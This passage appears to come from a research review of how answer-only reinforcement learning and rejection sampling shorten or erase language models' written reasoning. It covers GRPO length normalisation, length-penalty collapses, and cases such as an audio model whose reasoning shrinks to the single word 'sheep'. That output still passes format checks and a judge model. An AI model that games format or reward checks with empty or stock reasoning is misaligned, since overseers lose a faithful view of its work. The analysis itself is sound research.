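Some developers discount on purpose to make reasoning shorter. Ayoub and colleagues apply the discount to the correctness reward and count only reasoning tokens as delay. For a policy with success probability $p$ and average successful length $L$, the return is approximately

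$$J_\gamma\approx p\,\big[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big].$$

For any finite set of policies, a discount factor close enough to 1 provably ranks them by accuracy first and by length only to break ties. A smaller factor can favour a shorter but less accurate policy.

How close to 1 the discount factor $\gamma$ must be to preserve reasoning depends on the lengths involved. Suppose 200 tokens of reasoning raise accuracy from 60% to 80%. Reasoning has the higher return only if $0.8\,\gamma^{200}>0.6$, which requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.9986, so a factor of 0.999 would preserve the reasoning but 0.998 would not. If the bare answer is equally accurate, any discount favours it. In GRPO experiments on GSM8K and MATH, Ayoub and colleagues used discounting to shorten responses substantially while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training.

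*SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount factor that falls as a reasoning segment gets longer, and proves that correct solutions of any length still earn more reward than wrong ones. This rules out trading correctness for brevity, but it doesn't protect reasoning on questions the model can answer correctly without it.

### Length normalisation in GRPO

The standard GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over the responses in the group. Each token of response $i$ therefore has weight $A_i/\ell_i$, where $A_i$ is the advantage and $\ell_i$ the length in tokens. If two correct responses both have an advantage of +1, each token has weight 0.05 in a 20-token response and 0.005 in a 200-token one.

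The same division has the opposite effect on wrong responses. With an advantage of −1, each token of the short response gets −0.05 and each token of the long one gets −0.005, so long wrong responses lose less probability per token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias, which favours shorter responses among correct ones and longer responses among wrong ones.

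For the choice between reasoning and a bare answer, the two effects partly offset each other. Let $p$ again be the probability of reasoning, and $a$ and $b$ the accuracies with and without it. If $a=b$, bare answers gain more when they are right and lose more when they are wrong, and the expected change is zero. If the accuracies differ, normalisation multiplies the earlier slope, $p(1-p)(a-b)$, by

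$$\frac{1-p}{\ell_r}+\frac{p}{\ell_b},$$

where $\ell_r$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of reasoned and bare responses. With lengths of 200 and 20, this factor is 0.0455 when 90% of responses contain reasoning and 0.0095 when 10% do. A rare bare answer with an accuracy advantage would therefore spread almost five times as fast as a rare worked solution with the same advantage.

This derivation covers only the choice at the start of a response, and the balance can fail later. Suppose the model has written a few good steps and is now more likely to succeed than the group average. Finishing quickly and finishing slowly then both have a positive expected advantage, but the quick finish gets more weight per token. Normalisation could therefore shorten successful reasoning even if it never favoured leaving the reasoning out.

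Liu and colleagues removed the bias in a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by each response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, using MATH questions and an answer-only reward. Responses grew longer under both methods, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong responses on the test benchmarks much shorter. The visible effect of length normalisation in this experiment was long wrong responses, not missing reasoning. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by response length in five open-source implementations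 of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. *Know When to Stop* (2026) notes that *DAPO* offers another remedy, averaging the loss over tokens instead of over responses.

### Averaging in ordinary fine-tuning

The averaging rule could matter more in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because it has no wrong responses to offset the extra weight on short correct ones. For example, the accepted data might contain 90 worked solutions of 200 tokens each and ten bare answers of 20 tokens each.

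Per-token averaging gives every token in the dataset the same weight. Long responses account for almost all of the loss, but each response has only one opening, so the choice of how to begin counts once per response. A model that fits this data exactly will reason 90% of the time.

Per-sequence averaging takes the mean loss within each response first and then averages over responses. The opening token of a bare answer then counts ten times as much as that of a worked solution. The best fit at that position has odds of reasoning equal to

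$$\frac{90/200}{10/20}=0.9,$$

so the model would reason in only 47% of its responses. In general, one round of rejection sampling would multiply the odds of reasoning by

$$\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{\ell_b}{\ell_r}$$

instead of the $a/b$ of the odds rule. With equal accuracies and these lengths, reasoning would fall from 90% of responses to 47% after one round and 8% after two.

These figures assume an exact fit and a format choice made at the first token, so a real model would probably change more slowly. But developers can end up with per-sequence averaging unintentionally if memory limits force them to process one response at a time and the software averages each response's loss before combining the results. They could easily check for this by comparing the share of reasoned responses in the training data with the share the model produces after training.

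### Responses that reach the token limit

Every training run caps the number of tokens a model may generate. A response that reaches the cap before stating its answer scores zero, even if its reasoning is sound, so the cap lowers the measured accuracy of long reasoning. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it finishes its reasoning and 60% of the time when it gives a bare answer. If 40% of its reasoned responses reach the cap before answering, only 54% of reasoned responses will be scored correct. The odds rule would then favour bare answers, under both a rejection-sampling filter and a reinforcement-learning reward.

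ThinkPrune, a 2025 reinforcement-learning method, deliberately uses a cap on response length to make a model write less. As Ning and colleagues describe it, responses cut off by the cap usually earn no reward, so the model learns to write shorter ones. Training lowers the cap in stages to give the model time to adapt, and accuracy falls very little.

An ordinary cap on response length may have a similar effect. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on MATH with GRPO, an answer-only reward and a cap of 6,144 tokens. On MATH-500, a 500-question test subset, the model's average response length fell from 4,834 to 2,962 tokens, while accuracy rose slightly, from 90.2% to 91.5%. The untrained model's average was close enough to the training cap that some of its responses probably exceeded it, but He and colleagues didn't test how much of the shortening the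 cap caused.

Plain GRPO doesn't always shorten responses this much. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with an answer-only reward, and its average response length on the same test fell only from 5,577 to 5,440 tokens.

### Explicit penalties on length

Developers who want cheaper responses often subtract a length penalty from the reward or add a bonus for brevity. Even a penalty that is small compared with the full point for correctness can do harm, because GRPO's normalisation can make the penalty's size irrelevant.

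Suppose the model answers the baker's problem correctly four times, twice with working and twice without. Under an answer-only reward, all four advantages are zero. If a length penalty subtracts 0.2 from each worked solution, the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. A penalty of 0.002 gives the same advantages. Training then lowers the probability of the correct worked solutions as strongly as it lowered that of the wrong answers in the earlier example. *SmartThinker* (2026) raises the related objection that fixed penalty weights can give a correct but longer response a negative advantage.

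Training runs with length penalties have repeatedly collapsed. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish two patterns. In "length collapse", responses become drastically shorter while the reward keeps rising, whereas in "training collapse", both length and reward fall. They tested several penalties with GRPO, including a cosine reward, which varies with length along a cosine curve, and the penalty from Kimi k1.5, which compares each response's length with the shortest and longest in its group.

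In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps and varied how the reward treated the length of correct and wrong responses. The table gives MATH-500 results from their experiments and those of Wang and Dai. The starting figures are for plain GRPO in Wang's experiments and for the model before this training in the others.

| Experiment | Length term in the reward | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
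|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama3.1-8B | Cosine reward | 599 → 11 | 28.8 → 10.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama3.1-8B | Kimi penalty | 599 → 97 | 28.8 → 21.4 |
| Dai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Penalty on correct responses only | 5,577 → 507 | 93.4 → 86.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Brevity bonus for correct responses, first run | 5,553 → 2,255 | 88.8 → 84.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | The same bonus, second run | 5,553 → 591 | 88.8 → 59.6 |
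| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | The same bonus, plus a length term of weight 0.01 for wrong responses | 5,553 → 901 | 88.8 → 65.8 |

Only Llama trained with the cosine reward gave essentially bare answers, averaging nine tokens per response over five benchmarks. It scored 25.8% on GPQA, a four-way multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give 25%. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the same reward, still averaged 463 tokens, but Wang and colleagues show it answering one inequality problem with only the boxed solution. The other collapsed models in the table averaged 97 to 901 tokens, too few for the harder questions.

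The damage depended heavily on how hard the problems were. In Dai's collapsed run, accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 95.4% to 94.6%, even though responses shrank from 2,370 to 250 tokens. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 32.1%. An evaluation on easy questions could therefore miss most of the loss.

### What causes the collapses?

Lee and colleagues blame the length penalties applied to wrong responses. When every response in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and normalisation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. They describe the advantages as diverging, which overstates the problem. In a group of 16, normalisation keeps every advantage below about 3.9, and in their two-response example each advantage has a magnitude of exactly 1. However, the advantage per token of difference in length can grow without limit.

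Their experiments support this diagnosis only weakly. All three runs with a length term for wrong responses collapsed, but so did one of the two runs without it. All five runs also included the bonus for short correct responses, and the run with the largest weight on the wrong-response term, 0.10, collapsed last. In addition, the paper's formula as printed penalizes short wrong responses more than long ones, whereas its explanation is based on the opposite. Unless the formula is misprinted, the bonus for short correct responses is the more likely cause of the collapses.

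Dai's results also suggest that the pressure to shorten reasoning comes from correct responses. Their reward gave wrong responses zero regardless of length, and accuracy still began to fall after 40 steps. They also found that reasoning shrank faster when the training data was too easy. Normalisation would explain this, because easy questions produce more groups in which every response is correct and only length affects the advantage.

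Dai and colleagues avoided the collapse by penalizing length only in the 20% of groups with the highest share of correct responses. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 81.9% to 83.4%, with responses about half as long. Ning and colleagues, working with models that reason in internal vectors instead of text, penalized only correct responses. They centred the penalty on zero within each group, so that shortening every response equally would bring no reward. The penalty could still lead the model to sacrifice accuracy for brevity.

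A length penalty doesn't reliably produce short responses either. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that subtracted a length penalty from the correctness score, whether or not the response was right. Responses first became shorter without losing accuracy, then grew again, mainly because wrong responses became longer. He and colleagues suspect that the model was losing the ability to complete valid solutions. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that penalizing the length of the whole response shortened it quickly but gave noticeably lower accuracy than weighting the penalty by each step's contribution.

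These collapses all come from reinforcement learning, but a preference for short responses could also remove written reasoning quickly in rejection sampling. Suppose developers draw four responses per question from the model in the odds-rule example and keep the shortest correct one. That model reasons in 90% of its responses and is right 60% of the time when it does and 80% when it doesn't. Each sample has an 8% chance of being a correct bare answer, so 28% of questions produce at least one among their four samples. Bare answers would then make up 29% of the training set after one round and 66% after two. With an answer-only filter that keeps every correct response, they would make up 13% and 16%.

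## In which experiments did the reasoning disappear?

Three research groups have reported that written reasoning shrank during reinforcement learning even though the reward contained no length penalty. Their models made yes/no judgements about content, answered questions about audio recordings, or acted as agents in simple games. The audio model ended up writing practically no reasoning. Most of the others still wrote some, but less than before, and some also became less accurate.

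### Yes/no judgements at Netflix

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to check content for Netflix's recommendation system. Human annotators supplied the labels for four tasks:

- Query sensitivity: does a user's query violate the guidelines on sensitive content?
- Response sensitivity: does a generated response comply with those guidelines?
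- Text quality: does the text of a response address the query?
- Title quality: does the catalogue title in a response address the query?

The models wrote their reasoning and their answer in separate tags, and the reward depended only on whether the answer matched the annotators' label. Each run lasted 400 steps, with eight responses per question. Besides GRPO, Dong and colleagues tried Dr. GRPO and GSPO, which computes its updates from the probability of a whole response instead of token by token.

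The table gives macro-F1, averaged over five runs. F1 combines precision and recall for one label, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rarer label counts as much as the more common one.

| Task | Model | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, with reasoning | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | Qwen | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
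| Query sensitivity | Mistral | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| Response sensitivity | Qwen | 0.561 | 0.520 | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.504 |
| Response sensitivity | Mistral | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| Text quality | Qwen | 0.458 | 0.512 | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.565 |
| Text quality | Mistral | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.490 | 0.505 | 0.520 |
| Title quality | Qwen | 0.544 | 0.539 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.526 |
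| Title quality | Mistral | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.542 | 0.550 |

Training made Qwen worse on three of the four tasks under every algorithm, while Mistral improved on all four. Under GRPO, the average length of completed responses dropped sharply after about 70 steps. Qwen's responses shrank from about 300 to 170 tokens on query sensitivity and from about 280 to 150 on title quality. A yes/no answer needs only a few tokens, so a good deal of text remained, even though Dong and colleagues describe the reasoning as collapsing towards zero length.

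The choice of checkpoints may explain part of the mismatch. For each run, the paper reports the checkpoint with the best validation score, which could come from before the length reached its lowest point. But this makes the accuracy results harder to explain. A checkpoint from the first few steps should be almost identical to the untrained model and score about 0.805 on query sensitivity, so the run's best checkpoint shouldn't score as low as 0.749. Either the selection left out the earliest checkpoints or the validation scores were a poor guide to the test scores.

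Lengths are also not reported for Mistral, or for Qwen under Dr. GRPO and GSPO. The two alternative algorithms recovered little of the lost accuracy, but it is unclear whether they preserved more of the reasoning.

### Did guessing overtake reasoning?

Dong and colleagues think that direct guessing improved faster than reasoning during training. Once guessing earned at least as much reward as reasoning, with far fewer tokens, the model stopped reasoning.

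Some change in accuracy during training does seem necessary to explain the result on query sensitivity. Reasoning raised Qwen's score from 0.748 to 0.805 before training, so under the odds rule with fixed accuracies, reasoning should have become more common. But if reasoned responses started at 80% accuracy and gained 0.05 percentage points per step, while guesses started at 75% and gained 0.15, guesses would catch up at step 50 and selection would favour them from then on. This would produce a delay followed by a fall in reasoning, roughly the observed pattern.

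However, the evidence for this account is weak. Dong and colleagues plot response length during training, but not the separate accuracies of guesses and reasoned responses. They could have measured these by sorting the samples from each step by length and comparing the success rates of short and long ones. In addition, GRPO rewards a response for being correct, regardless of how quickly that type of response is improving, so guesses would have to become more accurate than reasoned responses before the reward favoured them.

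If that had happened, the trained model should have scored above 0.805 on query sensitivity, but it scored 0.749. At least two explanations could reconcile this score with their account. Guessing may have overtaken reasoning on the training questions but not on the test set. Or the model may have earned more reward while its macro-F1 fell, since the reward counts every correct answer equally. If 85% of the labels were "no", a model that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.46. The labels do appear to be uneven, because a later run on the same task had 90.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.851, a larger difference than balanced labels would give.

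Saving tokens is a weaker explanation for the missing reasoning, because the reward didn't depend on length and responses of 300 tokens were far below the cap of 8,192. Length normalisation could have favoured short correct responses, but Qwen still scored only 0.758 with Dr. GRPO, which removes it.

How much reasoning helped Qwen before training also didn't predict how much of it Qwen would lose. Responses shrank by 46% on title quality, where reasoning had made almost no difference, and by 43% on query sensitivity, where it had helped. However, the scores from before training come from two different prompts. The selection rule depends on how accurate Qwen's occasional short answers were when the prompt asked for reasoning, which those scores don't measure.

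Dong and colleagues attribute the contrast between Qwen and Mistral to Qwen's heavy training in mathematics. They believe this training left Qwen with a rigid style of reasoning that suits proofs better than judgements about tone or sensitivity. This explanation remains a guess, because they compare only two models, which differ in many other ways. It also fits poorly with the results on text quality, where Qwen improved under all three algorithms.

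Whatever the cause, plain GRPO with an answer-only reward didn't lead Qwen to the best available behaviour. When trained with an added length bonus that only correct answers could earn, the same model wrote about 980 tokens per response and reached 0.851 on query sensitivity, so it was capable of using longer reasoning on this task.

### An audio model that repeats its answer

The most complete loss occurred in a model that answers multiple-choice questions about recordings. In *Escape the Language Prior*, Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, which accepts audio as well as text. The reward mainly combined an answer-only reward for correct answers with a format reward for using the required reasoning and answer tags.

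Reasoning fell from an average of 62.6 words at the start to 1.75 at step 996. By then, every response in the logged sample contained at most three words of reasoning. Accuracy on the training questions kept rising and reached 83.4%, so the reward curve looked normal throughout.

Xiao and colleagues print examples from three stages. At first, the model described crowing and clucking in a recording, noted that nothing sounded like a parrot, horse or duck, and then answered that a rooster was crowing. Later, it began its reasoning with the word "chicken" and then supported that choice with circular text. At the end, the reasoning and the answer were each just the word "sheep".

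At the second stage, the response was still long and had the right layout, but the model chose its answer before writing any justification. Measuring length alone would have missed this change. Checking that the reasoning block was non-empty would have missed even the last stage, because the block still contained the word "sheep".

The main experiments in the same paper also used a second language model as a judge, which rejects a response only if the reasoning contradicts the answer or visibly breaks off. If the judge also contributed to the reward in this run, it would probably have accepted the reasoning "sheep" followed by the answer "sheep".

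Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning became shorter because short responses take less computation to generate and are less likely to contain formatting errors. The reward didn't penalise computation, but the second reason is plausible. If each word had a 0.1% chance of breaking the required format, about 6% of responses with 63 words of reasoning would break it, compared with 0.2% of those with two words. Shorter reasoning would then earn more reward even if the answers were equally accurate. They didn't measure how formatting errors varied with length, so this explanation is also untested. Their version of GRPO also kept the length normalisation that favours short correct responses.

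Whether the reasoning disappeared depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, which its developers had trained to reason at length, still averaged 477 tokens per response in an 800-step run with GRPO. The Instruct version already tended to answer briefly, so many of its sampled responses were short from the start.

### A remedy that needs existing reasoning

Xiao and colleagues designed Modality-Aware Policy Optimization (MAPO) for a related problem, in which an audio model pays less and less attention to the recording as it writes a long response and relies on its own earlier description instead. MAPO adds two things to GRPO.

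The first is a set of token weights. At each position $t$, the method compares how uncertain a text-only reference model is about the next token with how uncertain the trained model is when it also has the audio:

$$\Delta h_t=H\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x_{\text{text}})\big)-H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\big).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the prediction, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the question and $x$ is the question plus the recording. After "the animal is a", the recording might narrow the choice considerably, so the difference would be large. After "on the other", the next word would probably be "hand" with or without the recording, so the difference would be close to zero. Tokens with a larger absolute difference get a larger share of the update, whereas GRPO gives every token of a response the same weight.

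The second addition penalizes content words, such as nouns and verbs, that the model generates with little attention to the audio. The penalty grows towards the end of the response and is ten times stronger when the answer is wrong.

On the Thinking model, MAPO raised average accuracy over four audio benchmarks to 73.25%, compared with 70.95% for GRPO. The model trained with MAPO also relied more on the recordings. On 200 questions that the pretrained model couldn't answer without audio, replacing the recording with silence lowered accuracy from 67% to 17% with MAPO and from 60% to 21% with GRPO.

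The results on the Instruct model were much less encouraging. MAPO kept an average of 53.7 words of reasoning, about 30 times as many as GRPO, but the model scored 75.9% on the MMAU benchmark, slightly below its 76.5% before training. Much of the text was fluent but didn't connect the sounds it mentioned to a conclusion. Xiao and colleagues say that MAPO can preserve and improve existing reasoning but can't create it. When few words in a response depend on the audio, the differences in uncertainty shrink and MAPO behaves almost like ordinary GRPO. They also note that greater attention to a recording doesn't prove that each reasoning step is faithful to it.

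Accuracy on the training questions was almost the same with and without written reasoning, at 84.2% for MAPO, which kept it, and 83.4% for GRPO, which lost it. If reasoning contributed that little, the reward barely favored keeping it, and a slight preference for short or well-formatted responses could have been enough to remove it. The paper doesn't report benchmark accuracy for the collapsed GRPO run, so it is unclear whether the lost reasoning would have helped on new questions.

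### Agents that go back to acting directly

An earlier case comes from *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that act over several turns. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on small games with GRPO and PPO. In Bandit, the model chooses once between two options named after professions, such as teacher and engineer. The engineer is riskier but has the higher payoff. A reversed version swaps these associations, so the names are misleading. In Sokoban, the model pushes boxes onto target squares over several turns and can't pull them back.

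The reward came from the game, with a small penalty of 0.1 for responses that lacked the required reasoning and answer structure. The study also trained models without a reasoning block for comparison. The table gives the reported lengths in tokens.

| Game | Prompt | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | With reasoning | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Bandit | Without reasoning | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
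| Reversed Bandit | With reasoning | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Reversed Bandit | Without reasoning | 12.7 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Sokoban | With reasoning | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 |
| Sokoban | Without reasoning | 68.6 | 55.3 | 60.0 |

Wang and colleagues label these figures as the length of the reasoning block, but models without such a block have lengths of 12 to 69 tokens, so the count seems to include the action and its tags. Subtracting the lengths without reasoning gives a rough estimate of the reasoning alone. By this estimate, the loss was more severe than the raw figures suggest. Reasoning fell from 53 tokens to 5 (only a few words) in Bandit, from 56 to 18 in reversed Bandit and from 239 to 30 in Sokoban.

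Training without reasoning affected accuracy differently across the games. On Bandit, the model trained with reasoning chose correctly every time on two professions it hadn't seen in training, while the model trained without it did so 81% of the time. On the reversed version, they scored 68% and 56%. After training on Sokoban, the two models scored about the same on the original game, at 21.5% and 20.7%. On a version with new symbols, the model without reasoning did better, at 26.2% against 18.8%.

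Wang and colleagues conclude that models go back to choosing actions directly when reasoning brings no distinct reward. This fits Sokoban well. They suggest that rewards in multi-turn games are too sparse and delayed to separate good reasoning from lucky trial and error, and they show incoherent or invented reasoning that still earned high rewards. But sparse, delayed rewards can't explain why reasoning shrank in Bandit, which has only one turn. It shrank by a larger proportion there than in Sokoban, even though it helped.

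The Bandit model may have needed only a few words, such as a note that engineers earn more but take greater risks. Training could then have removed the padding and kept the useful part. The reversed version fits this explanation, because its names mislead the model and the model kept more than three times as much reasoning.

The format penalty didn't prevent this, because a model can avoid the penalty by writing just five tokens between the right tags, without reasoning about the game.

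### Reasoning that fits any question

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, looks more closely at what remains after the reasoning shrinks. The researchers trained mostly Qwen2.5-3B models on games, mathematics, web shopping and programming. They describe a failure called template collapse, in which a model writes varied and fluent reasoning that hardly depends on the question. In Sokoban, for example, "I should move the box closer to the target while avoiding the walls" would fit almost any board.

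Developers often monitor training through entropy, or how varied the responses are. Let $X$ be the input and $Z$ the reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

The term $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much responses to the same input vary. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much can be inferred from the reasoning about which input it belongs to. A model that repeats a stock text with random variations has a high $H(Z\mid X)$ but an $I(X;Z)$ near zero, so anyone who tracks only $H(Z\mid X)$ will miss the problem.

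Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information with a matching test. They take a piece of reasoning, compute how likely the model would be to write it for each input in the batch, and check whether the likelihood is highest for the true input. With 64 inputs, stock reasoning would pass about 1.6% of the time. In their runs, the pass rate fell well before success on the task did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, a measure of this kind correlated moderately and positively with final performance (0.39), while entropy correlated weakly and negatively (−0.11 to −0.14).

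If reasoning contains no information about the question, it can't pass any on to the answer, so a very low score is good evidence that the model isn't using what it writes to solve the problem. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model is using it, because text can depend on the question without being reasoning. The audio model's "sheep", for example, depends on the recording, so it could pass the matching test even though it contains no reasoning.

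Reasoning also became shorter in all eight of the paper's plots, which cover tasks such as robot control, navigation and visual puzzles. Two of the plots show Sokoban, one with the group's remedy and one without, so the remedy didn't stop the shortening.

Wang and colleagues' explanation concerns questions on which all responses earn similar rewards. These questions give the model little information about which response was better, but the training objective also includes a penalty for diverging from the reference model and a bonus for entropy, which act at full strength on every question. When the researchers sorted questions by reward variance, the part of the update that came from the reward grew with the variance, while the part from the other two terms stayed flat. They argue that these two terms gradually erase the differences between the model's reasoning on different inputs.

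When an easy question produces a GRPO group of all-correct responses, these extra terms can still change the model. This argument is more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the penalty. The penalty pulls the model towards what the reference model would write for that particular input, so it should help preserve reasoning that depends on the input, if the reference model had any.

The remedy is to rank questions by the variance of their rewards and train only on those with the highest variance. With PPO, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The researchers also trained four models, each on a different quarter of the questions. Both success and mutual information declined steadily from the quarter with the highest variance to the one with the lowest. This supports the claim that reward variance matters,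 but it doesn't show that the penalty and the entropy bonus cause the damage.

### Has rejection sampling itself caused a collapse?

No published run appears to show a model that stopped writing its reasoning after plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning that filtered only on the final answer. The nearest result is the arithmetic experiment by Zelikman and colleagues, where sampling at a higher temperature led the model to write meaningless intermediate steps.

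Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, did use a form of rejection sampling to remove reasoning, but they did so on purpose. They wanted a shopping assistant that would reason only when necessary. For each request, they sampled equal numbers of responses from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and off. The score was 1 for a correct tool call and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for each sentence of reasoning:

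$$r=\mathbf{1}(\text{correct})-\alpha\,s\,|t|,$$

where $|t|$ is the number of sentences, $s$ is the share of sampled responses that were correct and $\alpha$ was 0.01. Ten sentences therefore cost 0.1 on a request that the model always handled correctly, and 0.02 on one that it handled correctly a fifth of the time.

Ge and colleagues then formed pairs of responses, favoring pairs with a large difference in score, and trained on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. The final model reasoned in 6.1% of cases, was right 89.2% of the time and used 88 tokens per response. A model trained without one additional loss term reasoned in every case, was right only 63.8% of the time and used 452 tokens per response.

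That additional term directly raises the probability of the preferred response, which is the same imitation step that rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses. The comparison suggests that imitating selected responses can remove reasoning very effectively when the selection favours short responses and half the candidates contain no reasoning. A filter that checks only the answer doesn't favour short responses, and its candidates usually come from a prompt that asks for reasoning. *LightReasoner* (2025), for instance, includes a rejection-sampling baseline that it describes as a simplified form of common practice. The models answered each GSM8K question once under a chain-of-thought prompt, and the filter kept the responses with the right answer. With such a prompt, bare answers may be too rare to become the model's usual response. Papers on rejection sampling also tend to report accuracy rather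 than the share of responses with reasoning, so a moderate loss of reasoning could easily go unnoticed.

Some of the reinforcement learning results should carry over to training on filtered responses. A filter that checks the answer and the tags would accept the "sheep" response whenever a sheep was the right answer. The selection pressure behind the odds rule applies to both methods.

The speed of the collapse is less likely to carry over to rejection sampling. In the audio run, the model could lose a few words at a time over almost 1,000 steps because new samples kept coming from the latest, slightly terser version. A single round of rejection sampling uses only the original model's responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 has three words of reasoning or fewer, and these responses are always right while the rest are right half the time. After one round, the short responses would make up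 two in 1,000, and they would take ten rounds to become the majority. Methods such as STaR, which restart each round from the original weights, may slow the drift further if fine-tuning fits the accepted data imperfectly.

GRPO also lowers the probability of everything in a response with a wrong answer, whereas rejection sampling, as *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes it, leaves that response out. On Netflix's tasks, where annotators can disagree, GRPO could therefore penalize careful reasoning that led to a defensible answer that was marked wrong. Basic rejection sampling also lacks the entropy bonus and the penalty for diverging from a reference model, so the explanation in *RAGEN-2* doesn't apply to it.

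But any bare answers that pass the filter become training examples. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) tests the effect of such examples directly, through ordinary fine-tuning on data whose reasoning is empty or missing.

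## When does answer-only training keep or lengthen the reasoning?

The written reasoning grew longer in the best-known case of reinforcement learning on correct answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a large pretrained model that it trained with GRPO without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the correct layout. During 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the average response to the training questions became steadily longer.

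The training set-up gave the model plenty of room to reason. The prompt told it to reason first and then answer, using separate tags for each. Responses could initially run to 32,768 tokens. When DeepSeek doubled this limit at step 8,200, accuracy and response length both jumped. The reward for following this layout can't explain the growth in length, because the model could earn it in full by writing only a few words between the tags.

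Smaller models show the same trend. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied this kind of training to base models from several families. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 iterations, while its accuracy more than tripled. In some unstable runs, responses grew longer only because the model repeated itself until it hit the token limit, but for most models the extra length seemed meaningful.

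Responses can also keep getting longer after the extra length stops being useful. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which covers the training of a trillion-parameter model, calls this "length inertia". Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled the average response length but brought little extra reward. The paper suggests this happens because the loss weights every token equally, which gives long correct responses more total credit. That is at best a partial explanation, since long wrong responses are also penalized more in total.

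### Training with thinking switched off

R1-Zero's prompt asked for reasoning, so that experiment doesn't show what happens when the prompt discourages reasoning. Qwen3 models can be used to test this because they have both a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, in which the prompt already contains an empty thinking block and the model goes straight to its solution. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models in the non-thinking mode, using GRPO and an answer-only reward. The solutions still contained working as well as a final answer. The table gives results on 90 AIME problems. Reflection words are expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me check".

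| Model | Average tokens | Reflection words per response | Internal shift after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 0.56 |

The 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. In thinking mode, the same model scored 74% before any of this training.

The last column measures how far the network's internal state moved towards its thinking mode. As a network reads text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. Zhu and colleagues had the original model read a fixed set of responses twice, once after a thinking prompt and once after a non-thinking prompt, and averaged the activations at a middle layer. Call the difference between the two averages $\mathbf{v}$. They then had the trained model read the same responses after the non-thinking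 prompt. Call its difference from the original model in that mode $\boldsymbol\delta$. The shift is

$$\alpha=\frac{\boldsymbol\delta\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}.$$

A value of 0 means that training didn't move the activations in the thinking direction, and 1 means that it moved them by the whole gap between the modes. If a layer had only two activations, with $\mathbf{v}=(10,0)$ and $\boldsymbol\delta=(5.6,5.8)$, the shift would be 0.56. These proportions match the 8B model, which moved about as far in other directions as in the thinking direction. The models processed identical text each time, so longer responses didn't cause the shift.

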